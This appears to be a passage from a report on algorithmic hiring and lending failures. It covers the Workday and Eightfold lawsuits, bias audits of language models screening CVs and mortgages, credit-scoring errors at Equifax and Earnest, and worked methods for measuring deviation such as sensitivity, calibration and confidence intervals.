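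A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs count more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On those figures, about 92% of applications led to no offer. Someone with a 2% chance of an offer from each employer would have a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Mobley therefore needs evidence of how the software affected large groups of applicants.

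#### Can a software vendor be liable?

US discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Federal judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, noting in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated such functions to it.

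Judge Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a screening tool, knowing but not telling them that it rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know, so nobody would be liable for it unless the law also covered agents. The judge said Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software merely applied an employer's own criteria, and compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age.

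She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, but they must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

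The EEOC had supported Mobley at this stage, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Applicants with disparate impact claims under federal law now depend largely on private lawsuits.

#### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people join by opting in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must meet three conditions:

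- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically

Candidate Skills Match, one of the tools in dispute, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant rated "low" could qualify for the group to be notified even if a recruiter made the final decision. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, since its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period. Judge Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from those affected.

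Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) criticises the court for giving more weight to the plaintiffs' claims about the products than to Workday's evidence of what they do. But at this stage the plaintiffs only had to meet a standard close to plausibility, and the ruling's only effect was that potential members would be notified of the case. Workday could challenge the collective again once the parties had exchanged evidence, and it has done so.

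Two rulings in 2026 allowed most of the case to proceed. In March, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot, so this part of the case may be vulnerable on appeal.

On 22 June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even though many of the applicants and jobs were outside the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with health conditions through indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it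 without permission.

#### Workday's defence

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

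Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, because software can disadvantage a group without using the characteristic itself, as the care-management algorithm did.

Workday's argument about who makes the decisions is stronger. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data. Workday also says that each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and that recruiters then decide whom to reject. If so, the features could affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, which would make a single nationwide case harder to justify.

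Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The court can learn little from this, since most applications fail anyway. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age or race, with and without the feature. The data exchanged in the case contain no ages, and Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

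Workday argues that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Applicants are unlikely to have such evidence because Workday and its customers hold the records. At the 2025 hearing, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an individual's Candidate Skills Match result. An employer that keeps its own record of which features were on, and the results they produced for each applicant, can determine without a lawsuit whether the AI scored someone.

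Employers are not part of the case, but if Workday shows that its customers make the decisions, future plaintiffs will have a reason to sue those customers. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise employers to find out how their tools rank candidates, to check outcomes regularly for disparate impact, and to review their audit rights in contracts with vendors.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

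In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* argues that these scores are consumer reports, legally similar to the credit reports and background checks that the 1970 Act regulates. The case does not depend on proving discrimination.

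The Act defines a consumer report broadly, to include information about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in employment decisions. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines applications with data from sources such as LinkedIn, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". Applicants cannot see the reports or correct mistakes in them.

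In its April request to dismiss the case, Eightfold replied that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about the basic fact of where the data come from. The plaintiffs can also no longer rely on federal guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2024 that the Act covered algorithmic hiring scores, but Built In reports that the bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025.

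The plaintiffs would have to prove only that the Act applied and Eightfold did not comply, not that a score was biased or even wrong. A win could also help applicants find errors themselves, because employers that use consumer reports must give applicants a copy before rejecting them on the basis of one. An applicant could then discover, for example, that the software had missed five years of experience, and tell the employer while the job was still open.

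### What happens when only the name changes

Researchers can test for discrimination without waiting for a lawsuit by giving a model the same CV under different names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, testing three models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. They used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of the tests. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they do not measure how often a White applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant.

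Audits of chatbot-style models in 2025 found more mixed results. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An, Huang and colleagues, tested how five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. The gaps could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. At that rate, an employer screening 10,000 people from the disadvantaged group could wrongly turn away 100 to 300 of them.

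In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 occupations. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that newer models had less gender and racial bias than older ones, but still had significant bias by educational background.

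Differences in the task explain some of the disagreement. When the models Rozado tested rated each CV separately, the advantage for women was negligible. A forced choice magnifies trivial differences, because a CV rated 8.01 beats one rated 8.00 every time. Most of the models also tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt, so an employer that lists applicants alphabetically could favour those whose names come early in the alphabet.

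Bias also depends on the job and the model. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested several smaller open models on 332,044 real job adverts, asking them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for an interview. Most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across models.

A model that passes a simple test can still fail in a realistic setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions not to discriminate removed bias in simple tests. The bias returned when the prompts included details an employer might well add, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White applicants and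 women over men. Rejecting someone for being White or male is also discrimination under US law. Developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid more familiar forms of discrimination.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, found that models that retrieve CVs were about as sensitive to changes unrelated to the applicant's group as to changes of name. Part of the apparent race or gender bias may therefore be general instability, which is still a fault in a system used to decide who gets an interview.

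Changing only the name on a CV can also fail to reveal discrimination. Amazon's tool responded to the word "women's" and to particular verbs, so it might have treated the same CV identically under a man's and a woman's name. The disability claim against Workday concerns employment gaps, which a name change doesn't affect.

Developers have released several generations of models since these audits, so the published figures are a poor guide to the tools employers use now. Punzi and colleagues warn that a vendor building a recruitment tool on someone else's language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the tool. An employer can still test the product with its own job descriptions and settings, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

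## How have credit systems failed, and who noticed?

Lenders have better evidence than employers about whether their systems work because they see which borrowers repay, though only months or years after the decision. The trade press reported one of the failures below, a state attorney general alleged another, and academics found others in loan records and experiments.

### From credit file to loan

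Several companies usually contribute to a lending decision. Banks, card companies and debt collectors report people's accounts to a credit reporting agency, which keeps a credit file on each person. Software calculates attributes from the file, such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card, and a scoring model turns the attributes into a score. The lender combines the score with income and other data, often in its own model. The lender refuses applicants who fail a fixed rule or fall below its cut-off, and sets an interest rate for the rest.

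| Step | Example of a failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file | The same debt appears twice | The person seems to owe more than they do |
| Attributes | Software counts time up to the wrong date | The scoring model receives false information |
| Score | The file contains too little history | The estimate of risk is imprecise |
| Rules and cut-off | A rule excludes people who could repay | A reliable applicant is never assessed |
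| Price | The model misjudges the risk of a whole group | Its members pay too much or too little |

Later steps rarely correct an earlier error. If a debt appears twice in a credit file, even a scoring model that works perfectly will produce a score that is too low, and a lender that applies its cut-off correctly may then refuse the loan.

### Equifax's wrong scores

On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three major US credit reporting agencies, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the company had put test code into live use, so some attributes that depend on dates were calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one. If that date was in the past, for example, a person's accounts would look newer than they were, which tends to lower a score, but a recent late payment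 might not count, which would raise it.

The fault was in the data and software that supplied the scoring formulas, and the formulas had not changed. The same fault would have affected a simple formula and a sophisticated AI model alike.

Equifax's analysis found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* reports that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of at least 25 points. Both 25-point figures can be right if the larger one includes scores that rose, and Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a Wall Street Journal report that scores moved in both directions.

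It is less clear how many people lost a loan or overpaid for one. The CFPB says thousands may have been offered worse terms. Equifax said that only a small number of those affected may have received a different credit decision, according to Fortune (2022).

Equifax says it fixed the fault on 6 April; the CFPB says 8 April. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional reported the problem in May, according to the journalist Bienasz. Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, warned its clients on 1 June that about 12% of the scores Equifax released during the three weeks might be wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. The story reached the wider public only in August, when the Wall Street Journal covered it and Equifax published a statement.

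The operators at risk were the lenders, reportedly including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally. They could not see the fault, because most of the scores were right and a wrong score of 655 looks the same as a correct one. A lender testing its own model would have found nothing wrong. Comparing Equifax's scores with another agency's for the same applicants might have revealed the problem. Monitoring the overall distribution of scores, such as with the population stability index, could have missed it if errors that raised scores partly offset errors that lowered them.

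Equifax sent lenders corrected scores and advised people who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender, but few applicants could have known they were affected. A lender that had stored the score and date behind each decision could find these applicants itself and reconsider their applications.

In January 2025, nearly three years after the error, Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. The $15 million penalty also covered its poor handling of disputes about credit files. The order requires Equifax to review system changes that could materially affect people's files or reports, and to monitor their effects afterwards.

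The order describes a second coding error, from March 2022, that duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, so lenders could have kept receiving false data for seven months after the fix.

### Earnest's student loans

Earnest, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its lending was unfair. It denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The Massachusetts attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how Earnest made its decisions and what the office objected to.

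One objection concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score applicants for student loan refinancing, so two applicants with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores if their colleges had different default rates. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms, but the settlement doesn't state the size of the difference. Earnest stopped using the rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

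Another objection was to a fixed rule that Earnest used until June 2023, which automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The company applied the rule before assessing whether the person could repay, so a more accurate credit model would not have helped these applicants.

Much of this involved no machine learning. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) refers to "AI underwriting models", but Earnest's refinancing model was at first a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. Until 2018, staff could also override its recommendations on approval and price, and might, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and did not routinely record them. It later designed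 a model for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. Like Amazon's CV tool, that model would learn past preferences along with any real signs of ability.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, had not checked the effect of individual inputs, and had not tested its staff's decisions for discrimination. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any. Earnest built its own models, so it could have run these tests without a supplier's permission.

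Rejected applicants had little chance of discovering any of this. When the real reason for a refusal was missing from a drop-down menu, staff chose another, so some applicants received a false explanation.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and fixed rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory showing which models it used and when. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any later default. Without these records, neither the company nor a regulator could work out why a past applicant was refused.

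### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had got much better terms than his wife. Unlike Earnest's applicants, these couples could compare their results, and the gap looked like obvious discrimination.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The department analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, supplied by Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. It used regression analysis, a statistical method that can compare people while accounting for differences such as income and debt, and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics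 had similar outcomes.

The bank could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files. For example, the mortgage might name only one of them, or one might have several cards and the other only one.

The department did find faults in how the bank treated its customers. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result, and cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their credit limit. Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The department concluded that a quicker review would have made customers feel more fairly treated.

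The finding on discrimination is limited because the analysis treated differences in credit files as legitimate, even when a woman's file was thinner since the couple had put the mortgage in her husband's name. The analysis also could not show whether women and men with the same credit characteristics were equally likely to default.

### Women who paid too much for their risk

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined that second question using 79,251 personal loans from 2019 at a large US online lending platform. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or sex. If its prices matched the borrowers' risk, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. Instead, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic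 and Asian borrowers.

Women therefore paid too much for their risk, while Black borrowers got relatively cheap loans. The researchers considered whether the platform had deliberately sought lower returns from safer groups, but its target returns for men and Black borrowers were among the highest. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not explain the gaps either.

The most likely cause was poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a similar model from the same inputs. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's interest rates suggest the same errors, because among borrowers charged the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers. One weakness is that the platform did not know its customers' race or sex, so the analysis relied on estimates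 from their names and, for race, where they lived.

Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected the error, but US law forbids lenders from using either. The change would also have reduced approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. A lender that monitored only approval rates would have overlooked the women in this study, because they had all been approved.

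### Thin credit files

A credit score can be right on average for a group but unreliable for its members. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 5%, and two groups of 600 people apply, all with a true risk of 3%. People in the first group have long credit histories, and their estimates range from 2% to 4%, so the lender accepts them all. People in the second group have little recorded credit history ("thin files"), and their estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 6%. Their average estimate is still 3%, but the lender refuses the 100 people whose estimates are above 5%, even though their true risk is below the cut-off. This happens without any rule that mentions the group or sets a stricter cut-off for it.

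*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found this problem in VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score. The researchers linked the credit reports of 50 million people to data on their homes, incomes and likely ethnicity. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. To include applicants whom lenders had refused, the researchers checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

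They then tested whether a better model would solve the problem by training separate models for each group and by giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training. Neither change meaningfully narrowed the gap. About half of it came from differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults. This differs from the calibration error at the online lender, which information about race and sex could correct. A lender that adopts a more advanced model may still have too little information about these applicants.

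In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the credit data end in 2017. Imprecise scoring can also perpetuate itself, because someone who is refused credit has less chance to build the history that would make their next score more reliable.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

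Researchers have tested language models on mortgage applications in much the same way as on CVs. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real US applications, varying the applicant's stated race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

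The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. The gaps were wider for people with low credit scores, at 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 for interest. On an average mortgage of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower with a low score about $35,700 over 30 years.

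Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns. Lenders aren't allowed to use race in their decisions, so the researchers also replaced it with names or cities that suggested it, and disparities still appeared. In a separate set of real loans, Black and White borrowers had similar rates of late payment, so a difference in risk doesn't seem to justify the higher interest.

A short instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap to 0.14 points, but a later experiment suggests that operators should not rely on the instruction.

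In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They gave each model every application twice, once with the neighbourhood's real figures for income and minority population, and once with figures from a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions.

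Three of the four models refused the same applications significantly more often when they appeared to come from minority neighbourhoods. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of New York applications when they appeared to come from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% when they appeared to come from White neighbourhoods.

Instructions against bias had inconsistent effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. Qwen2.5-7B's gap rose from 4.1 to 6.8 points when it was told to be fair and comply with the law.

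These numbers probably don't apply directly to a working lender. The prompts in the second experiment contained no credit scores, savings or employment history, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also didn't use the format the models were trained on, which could have changed how the models responded to instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf language model for underwriting. Neither experiment included a human reviewer.

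Mistral-7B, the fourth model in the second experiment, would have passed an audit of its decisions because its refusal rates were almost identical for the two versions of each application. But its reasons for refusal differed. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York where it refused both versions, it listed "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. An applicant refused for "Other" cannot tell what to correct or dispute.

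## How is deviation from the intended output measured?

An operator can't measure how far a system deviates until it has decided what the system should have produced. It can compare the results with the provider's documented performance, the system's results at launch, or the human work that the system replaced, but a failing system can look normal in any of these comparisons.

### Choosing a yardstick

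Operators can start by comparing a system's results with its documented performance, because the European Commission's draft guidance treats results below that level as a malfunction. But the provider measured that performance on its own test cases, which may be very different from the operator's. The MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, concluded in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate real-world performance.

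*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case in which five models for chronic kidney disease had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in internal tests. On a second set of patients, their AUCs were 0.48 to 0.58, about as good as guessing. The researchers intended this as a stress test, with 7 of the 24 inputs missing and far fewer of the patients having the disease. Documented performance can also hide a failure when the provider chose the wrong target, as with the algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

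An operator's results at launch come from its own patients, applicants or borrowers, so they make a good baseline for detecting change. However, any fault present at launch becomes part of that baseline. Stable results can also mislead, because a system can influence the outcomes used to judge it. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, doctors may treat them less intensively, and the resulting poor outcomes make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that such a model can rank patients well both before and after launch. An alert that helps doctors prevent illness may seem to become less accurate, because the illness it predicted doesn't occur.

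Comparing the system with the human process shows whether it is an improvement, but people make mistakes too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI-drafted notes. For the cases with omissions, the researchers also checked 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand, and 21 of them left out the same item. The researchers inferred that the items were unimportant. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would excuse an omission that doctors make habitually and shouldn't. In recruitment, a CV tool that learned from managers who preferred men would agree closely with those managers, so comparing the two would not reveal the bias.

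An operator can reduce these risks by using more than one benchmark. For example, a lender could detect change by comparing the model's current results with those at launch, and use actual repayments to judge whether the model was good enough to begin with.

### Four measures

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Four of them cover most of what an operator needs to know about its cut-off and predicted risks.

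| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the cut-off | true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) | Share of real cases that the system flags |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) | Share of flagged people who are real cases |
| Observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio | observed events ÷ sum of predicted probabilities | Whether predictions are too low (above 1) or too high (below 1) on average |
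| Calibration slope | *b* in: logit(actual risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk) | Whether predictions are too extreme (below 1) or too cautious (above 1) |

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). An analyst estimates *a* and *b* from past cases with known outcomes.

Van Calster and colleagues calculate these measures for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a cut-off of 10% risk, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly. Its sensitivity was 414 ÷ 434, or 95%, and its PPV was 414 ÷ 578, or 72%. The O:E ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The slope of 0.93 was close to 1, which suggests that the model understated risk fairly evenly across the women.

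### Why a high AUC is not enough

AUC measures only how well a system ranks people. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk in the ovarian model by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged. But a woman with a 90% risk would then be given a risk of 0.9%, far below the cut-off, and the model would no longer recommend advanced surgery for anyone. A software update that lowers every credit score by five points would also leave the AUC unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that AUC does not account for differences in the harm caused by errors, such as a missed cancer and an unnecessary test.

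*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation after launch. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds, but calibration deteriorated, often before ranking detectably changed. Suppose a system's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.80, which might not worry anyone, while its calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.7. If the calibration intercept is 0, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% then has an actual risk of about 18%. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would wrongly leave that patient untreated.

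### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions, and 500 of the patients have the illness that its alert system is meant to detect. The provider documented a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The system should therefore catch 400 of the 500 patients, but it catches only 330. The number of false alarms is as expected.

| | As documented | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 400 | 330 |
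| Ill patients missed | 100 | 170 |
| False alarms | 950 | 950 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66% |
| PPV | 29.6% | 25.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The system misses 70% more patients with the illness than it should, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 percentage points because 95% of the patients don't have the illness.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, a measure that accounts for the harm of each kind of error. It is (true positives − *w* × false positives) ÷ all patients, where *w* is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of catching a case. If the hospital would accept nine false alarms to catch one more patient, *w* is 1/9. Net benefit then falls from 2.9% to 2.2%, a loss of about a quarter. It is still above zero, the value for having no alerts, so switching the system off could make things worse even though its output has deviated.

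#### How certain is the result?

The hospital also has to check whether chance could explain the result. A simple 95% interval for a proportion *p* is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For sensitivity, *n* is the number of patients who have the illness (500), not the number of admissions (10,000). The interval is about 62 to 70%, so chance is very unlikely to explain a result so far below 80%.

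After a month with 500 admissions, the hospital might have had only 25 patients with the illness, and the system might have caught 17 of them. Its sensitivity would be 68%, with a simple interval of about 50 to 86%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, is about 48 to 83%. Both intervals include 80%, so the hospital can't yet show that the system is failing, even though it is. If the system had caught 66 of 100 patients, the simple interval would be about 57 to 75%, and the failure would be clear. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases for this kind of evaluation.

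The hospital can examine the eight missed patients individually without waiting for 100 cases, and may find a cause such as a laboratory value in the wrong unit.

With 100,000 real cases, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 79.5% would be statistically significant but might make little practical difference. The MHRA therefore recommends thresholds that are both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. An operator can set such a threshold by deciding before launch how many additional missed cases it would tolerate.

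#### Finding the missed cases

An operator can measure PPV by following up only the people the system flagged, but to measure sensitivity it must also find the cases the system missed. In the example, 170 of the 8,720 patients without an alert were ill, or about 2%. A random check of 200 of their records would find only about four ill patients. The hospital would do better to start from confirmed diagnoses and then look up whether each patient had an alert.

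To find out how many qualified applicants a tool rejects, an employer has to assess some of the rejected applications itself. Suppose a CV tool passes 300 of 2,000 applications to recruiters, who judge 180 of the applicants to be qualified. The recruiters also assess a random 170 of the 1,700 rejected applications, without knowing the tool's scores, and find 17 qualified people. Because the sample covers a tenth of the rejected applications, the estimated number of qualified people rejected is 170, and the tool's sensitivity is 180 ÷ 350, or 51%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the sensitivity could be from about 42% to 66%. Counting only the 17 people found in the sample would wrongly give 180 ÷ 197, or 91%.

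### When predicted risks are wrong

Suppose a lender's model predicted an average default risk of 4% for 10,000 approved loans, but 6% of the borrowers defaulted. There were 600 defaults instead of the expected 400, an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1.5. The 95% interval for the default rate is about 5.5% to 6.5%, though the true uncertainty is wider because defaults tend to cluster in recessions.

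The model may still rank borrowers as well as before, with an unchanged AUC. But a lender whose policy is to refuse anyone with a risk above 5% will approve people with a predicted risk of 4% and an actual risk of 6%.

Predictions can be wrong even when the O:E ratio is 1. If a model predicts a 2% default risk for half the borrowers and 6% for the other half, but the actual default rates are 3% and 5%, the predicted and observed averages are both 4%. The calibration slope of about 0.47 shows that the model exaggerates the difference between safe and risky borrowers.

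*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit models on loans from a later period. The average gap between predicted and actual default rates was 7 to 8 percentage points. Rescaling the predictions removed 64% to 93% of this gap, so most of the error was in the level of the predictions. However, the rescaling used the outcomes of the later loans, which a lender would not have in time.

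One type of model in the study had a calibration slope of only 0.64 on the later loans, and the slope was just as poor, about 0.58, on data from the original period. Comparing the two periods correctly rules out drift caused by a change in the economy, but a lender that checked only for change since launch would miss the fault.

### Measuring errors in free text

Two good clinical notes of the same consultation can be worded differently, so reviewers have to count errors instead of checking for one correct output. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) compared notes with a transcript of the consultation. They counted omissions, hallucinations and factual inaccuracies. A factual inaccuracy contradicts what was said, for example by changing a year of symptoms to a week.

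In a test of seven AI scribes on eight consultations performed by actors, omissions made up 83.8% of all errors and 60% of the serious ones, although a hallucination or inaccuracy was more likely than an omission to be serious. A hospital that checks only whether the statements in a note are true would therefore miss most of the errors.

Researchers do not use these categories consistently. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described a patient's moderate heart valve disease as severe. The researchers called this a hallucination, but under Draper and colleagues' definitions it would be a factual inaccuracy. Such differences may partly explain why published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*.

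#### Rubrics and samples

A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging an output. It can be a single overall rating, a scale that describes what each score means, or a checklist of facts that a particular answer should contain. A checklist takes more work, but it shows the operator exactly which facts are missing.

The operator also has to choose which outputs to review. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the hospital asked physicians to assess ten of their draft notes on each of two days, which would cover most of their clinic notes for those days. Reviewing most of a day's notes prevents physicians from picking only memorable cases. Small samples can still miss rare errors. If reviewers find no serious error in 50 randomly chosen notes, the true rate could be almost 6%.

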